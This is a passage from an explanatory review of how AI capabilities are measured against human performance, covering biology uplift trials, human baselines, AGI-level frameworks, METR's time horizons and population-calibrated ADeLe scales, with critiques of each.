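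More practice with models might reduce the loss, though the evidence conflicts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether more practice helps, because people choose how much to use a model. They may use it more because they are keen, and so also work harder, or because they are struggling with the task.

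Laboratory trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that the best models could do, and by December 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old. Models can change a lot in that time. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated in February that the length of task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models then beat that trend. Hands-on biology may improve more slowly, since a better model doesn't improve its user's manual skill. A developer can run a written test on each new model before release, but an eight-week trial with 153 people is hard to fit in.

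### What would show that a novice had become an expert

Neither trial tested this directly. Hong and colleagues compared novices only with other novices, so their results can show that a model helps but not how close it brings them to professional performance. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but only for written answers. A trial of the stronger claim would have novices with a model, novices without one and working scientists do the same laboratory task.

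Such a trial might still overstate what the novices learned. Someone who succeeds by following a model's instructions may be unable to do the work without it, or may fail when something unexpected happens. This hardly matters for a safety threshold if the person will have the model throughout, because the danger comes from what they can do with it.

The higher thresholds concern help for experts, so measuring them requires expert participants. A model that helps an undergraduate only a little might help a virologist a lot, because the virologist is better at spotting its mistakes, or not at all, if the virologist already knows what it has to offer. In both trials, only novices used the models.

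## Scales calibrated on human populations

The human scores in AI testing often come from whoever was available, such as sixteen graduates or twenty children from one school. Since 2023, several teams have tried to build better scales by choosing the reference group more carefully, measuring each ability separately, or both. These scales make it much easier to see which abilities a model lacks, but are less useful for predicting which tasks within an ability it will get right.

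### Faults in human baselines

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues argued that human baselines need more rigour and transparency. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the faults that such reviews have found: small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and failure to report how uncertain the human score is.

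Uncertainty about the human average can by itself make a comparison inconclusive. Suppose five experts average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average for all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 85%, so a model that scores 80% hasn't clearly beaten that average.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three developers' reports from that spring, all published before the standard.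 The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Better reporting lets a reader judge a baseline, but someone still has to decide which people belong in it.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, from 2023, compares AI systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of them, an "expert" system reaches the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The framework also separates narrow systems from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version in which the chess program Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso and no general system has yet reached the competent level.

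"Skilled adults" means a different group for every task. For chess, it might mean everyone who knows the rules or only people who play in tournaments. The framework lists smart speakers such as Siri as competent, but it is hard to say which adults they should be compared with.

A Google DeepMind follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), answers part of this objection. It proposes a single norm group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. People and systems would do the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Each system would get a percentile for each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition.

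This plan has not yet been carried out. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests are missing for much of metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, learning and social cognition.

They describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten, so this profile is rarer than it sounds. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would fit it. If the faculties were unrelated, one in 1,024 would.

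### The ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores go together in people. Each ability is worth 10 points:

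| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are far more informative than the total. Between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 while the memory storage score stayed at zero, so GPT-5 could pass a calculus exam but couldn't retain what a user had told it the week before. These scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

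Pass marks on a set of tests define the well-educated adult, and the table gives no scores for real people. To earn the points for common sense, for example, a model must score above 85% on one set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about everyday morality. For the physics credit, it needs the top grade on two advanced high-school exams, which usually puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests and that a college degree isn't enough, so presumably many graduates would fall short.

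*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for a severe weakness. It recalculates the score with a range of exponents, some of which give weaknesses more weight. With an exponent of one half (take the square root of each ability's score, average the roots and square the result), GPT-5's 57% becomes 49%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, the zero for memory storage brings the total to 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile alongside the total.

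Deciding what counts as having an ability is harder. Models can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading very long records or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The same product could therefore fail a memory test under one scheme and pass it under the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for specifying its reference group, but points out that the definition doesn't settle whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when prompted.

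In 2025 the OECD also published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales for areas such as language, vision and social interaction. Each scale describes five levels, the highest being full human equivalence, and the OECD placed the leading systems at level 2 or 3. Policymakers can read the descriptions without knowing any benchmark, which is their main advantage. But the reference group is humans in general, and the levels aren't tied to how many people can do the tasks, so a move from level 2 to level 3 has no fixed size.

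### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to how long people would work, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays them to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version it used until this autumn, METR lacked valid timings and relied on an expert's value instead. It then fits a curve for each model:

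log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, α depends on the model's ability and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time used as the measure of difficulty. If β is 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one.

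GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

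The new tests also include work that needs judgment, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One objection to time horizons is that they overstate what models can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate with figures from inside two AI companies. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison uses extrapolations from another capability index, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, that its task times are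 for people new to a project, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. These points support the measurement but largely undermine the popular reading that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of anyone's job.

Equal steps in human time may also not be equal steps for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

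Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart may track progress in software ability quite well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

### A scale for the whole world's population

Romero and colleagues want a scale on which each level represents a share of the world's population. They start from ADeLe, a 2025 rating scheme by Lexin Zhou and colleagues. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 demands, using written descriptions of each level. The demands include verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, understanding other people, five kinds of knowledge, and attention. Two others are how unusual the task is and its "volume", which depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A long but simple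 sum would rate high on volume and low on knowledge.

These ratings are criterion-referenced. To connect them to people, Romero and colleagues assume that the share of the world's population who succeed falls by the same factor, called the base, with each added level. With a base of 10, the share is 10% to 100% between levels 0 and 1, 1% to 10% between levels 1 and 2, and 0.1% to 1% between levels 2 and 3.

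If 3% of people can answer a question, one of the paper's two formulas, −log₁₀(0.03), gives it a level of 1.52, which is in the 1-to-10% band. The other, −log₁₀(0.03/√10), gives 2.02. Romero and colleagues used the second formula when they fitted the scales to data. It raises every question by half a level, so it doesn't change the bases they found, but someone who looked up 2.02 in the bands would wrongly conclude that fewer than 1% of people can answer the question.

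**How the bases came out.** The data came from five collections of text-only questions with known human success rates, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. For each group of demands, Romero and colleagues kept only the questions on which that demand had the highest rating. They averaged the difficulty for people at each level and drew a straight line through the averages. The slope of the line gives the base:

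| Demand | Fitted base | Fall in human success over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 300-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 10-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |

If all the scales had a base of 10, as ADeLe's rule of thumb assumes, each fall would be 100-fold. Level 3 therefore means something quite different for volume than for comprehension, and comparing a model's levels on the two without correcting for this would be a mistake. After the correction, Romero and colleagues find that current models are stronger relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

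A base of 1 would mean that the levels are unrelated to human success, and the bases for comprehension and spatial reasoning are close to 1. For understanding other people, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings seemed easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having very few examples, and suggest moving some levels and writing harder questions for others. A new base can correct for levels that are too close together, but not for levels that have little to do with how many people succeed. The lines are also rough, since each runs through at most five averages.

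Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so language models estimated the results. In one PISA question, 15-year-olds had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The models were prompted to estimate what share of people worldwide would succeed, taking into account age, health, schooling and how much people forget after they leave school.

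Romero and colleagues tested this method where they knew the answer. They gave five language models the success rates of one subgroup, such as older people or a single country, and asked for the rates of the whole sample. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.92 to 0.98. The estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own rates were off by 7.

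On TIMSS, which covers school mathematics and science, the correlations were only 0.53 to 0.71. Using the subgroup rates without any adjustment gave 0.83, so the models seem to have made the estimated order of difficulty less accurate, though the figures aren't perfectly comparable because the 0.83 is an average over countries. The results also depended heavily on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to estimate the abilities of the whole world's population.

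An error of a given size also matters more at the higher levels. The average error on TIMSS was 12 to 16 percentage points. If 60% of people can answer a question, adding 12 points to that figure hardly changes the question's level, but raising the figure from 3% to 15% would lower the level from 1.52 to 0.82.

The world estimates can't be checked, and they vary between language models. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the paper's reference rates by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. Romero and colleagues report these differences as errors, but since nobody knows the true world rates, the reference rates are presumably those of the pupils who took the test. Whatever the reference rates represent, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from those of each other model by at least 34 points on average.

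Romero and colleagues answer the charge that their method is circular by comparing it to a unit of length based on the average human foot, which could be used to measure feet and everything else. This is a good defence of choosing humanity as the reference point. But the human baseline still has to be measured, and their method uses language models to estimate it instead.

Even with perfect data, the whole world's population would be an odd standard for some purposes because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may therefore reach this version of "human level" more easily than one based on healthy, educated adults. They add that once the scale is fixed, testers can place any group on it, such as 15-year-olds or doctors.

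### Difficulty within one ability

With a profile that scores memory and mathematics separately, testers don't have to assume that a model good at one is good at the other. But within each ability, tasks may still have a different order of difficulty for models than for people.

Percentiles also don't show which questions a system got right. Two systems at the 70th percentile for reasoning may have solved quite different questions, just as a child and a machine can each score six out of ten by getting different questions right. Likewise, a score of 85% doesn't show which 15% of the questions the model missed.

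METR's tasks give the best evidence that a human scale can order difficulty for machines. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well across the whole set, which ranges from a few seconds to about 30 hours. But it isn't a good guide to particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes is in that range, so a prediction based only on human time would have given it roughly even odds on each task.

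The pattern is similar across models. If success depended only on how long a task takes humans, repeated attempts by the same model at the same task would all have ended the same way about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time. A task's difficulty for a model evidently also depends on factors that human time doesn't capture.

The relation between the time a task takes humans and AI success can also be weak in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding that found little correlation between the two, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

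ADeLe is more likely than the other designs to explain such surprises. When a model fails a question that people find easy, the question may have a high rating on a demand that people barely notice. The 18 ratings could then predict the failure where a single difficulty score would not. Romero and colleagues argue that people's and models' errors are correlated when testers find a good measure of difficulty, and they cite METR's horizons and Zhou's reliability study. But both cover very wide ranges of difficulty, which inflates such correlations.

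An ADeLe level can describe a model in human terms only if both people and models succeed less often as the level rises. For people, the knowledge scale meets this condition reasonably well, but the comprehension scale barely does. A comprehension level could still help predict a model's results, but it would be little evidence of which people the model resembles.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests studying it with methods adapted from psychological research on babies and animals. Researchers who use these methods can't assume that their subjects approach a task as an adult human would.

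Nguyen and Fithian suggest a more modest change, which is to publish each time horizon with two plots. One would show how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans, and the other would show each model's chance of success on tasks of various lengths. Readers could then see where the human scale stops distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may level off again among tasks longer than those they studied. METR has since added such tasks.
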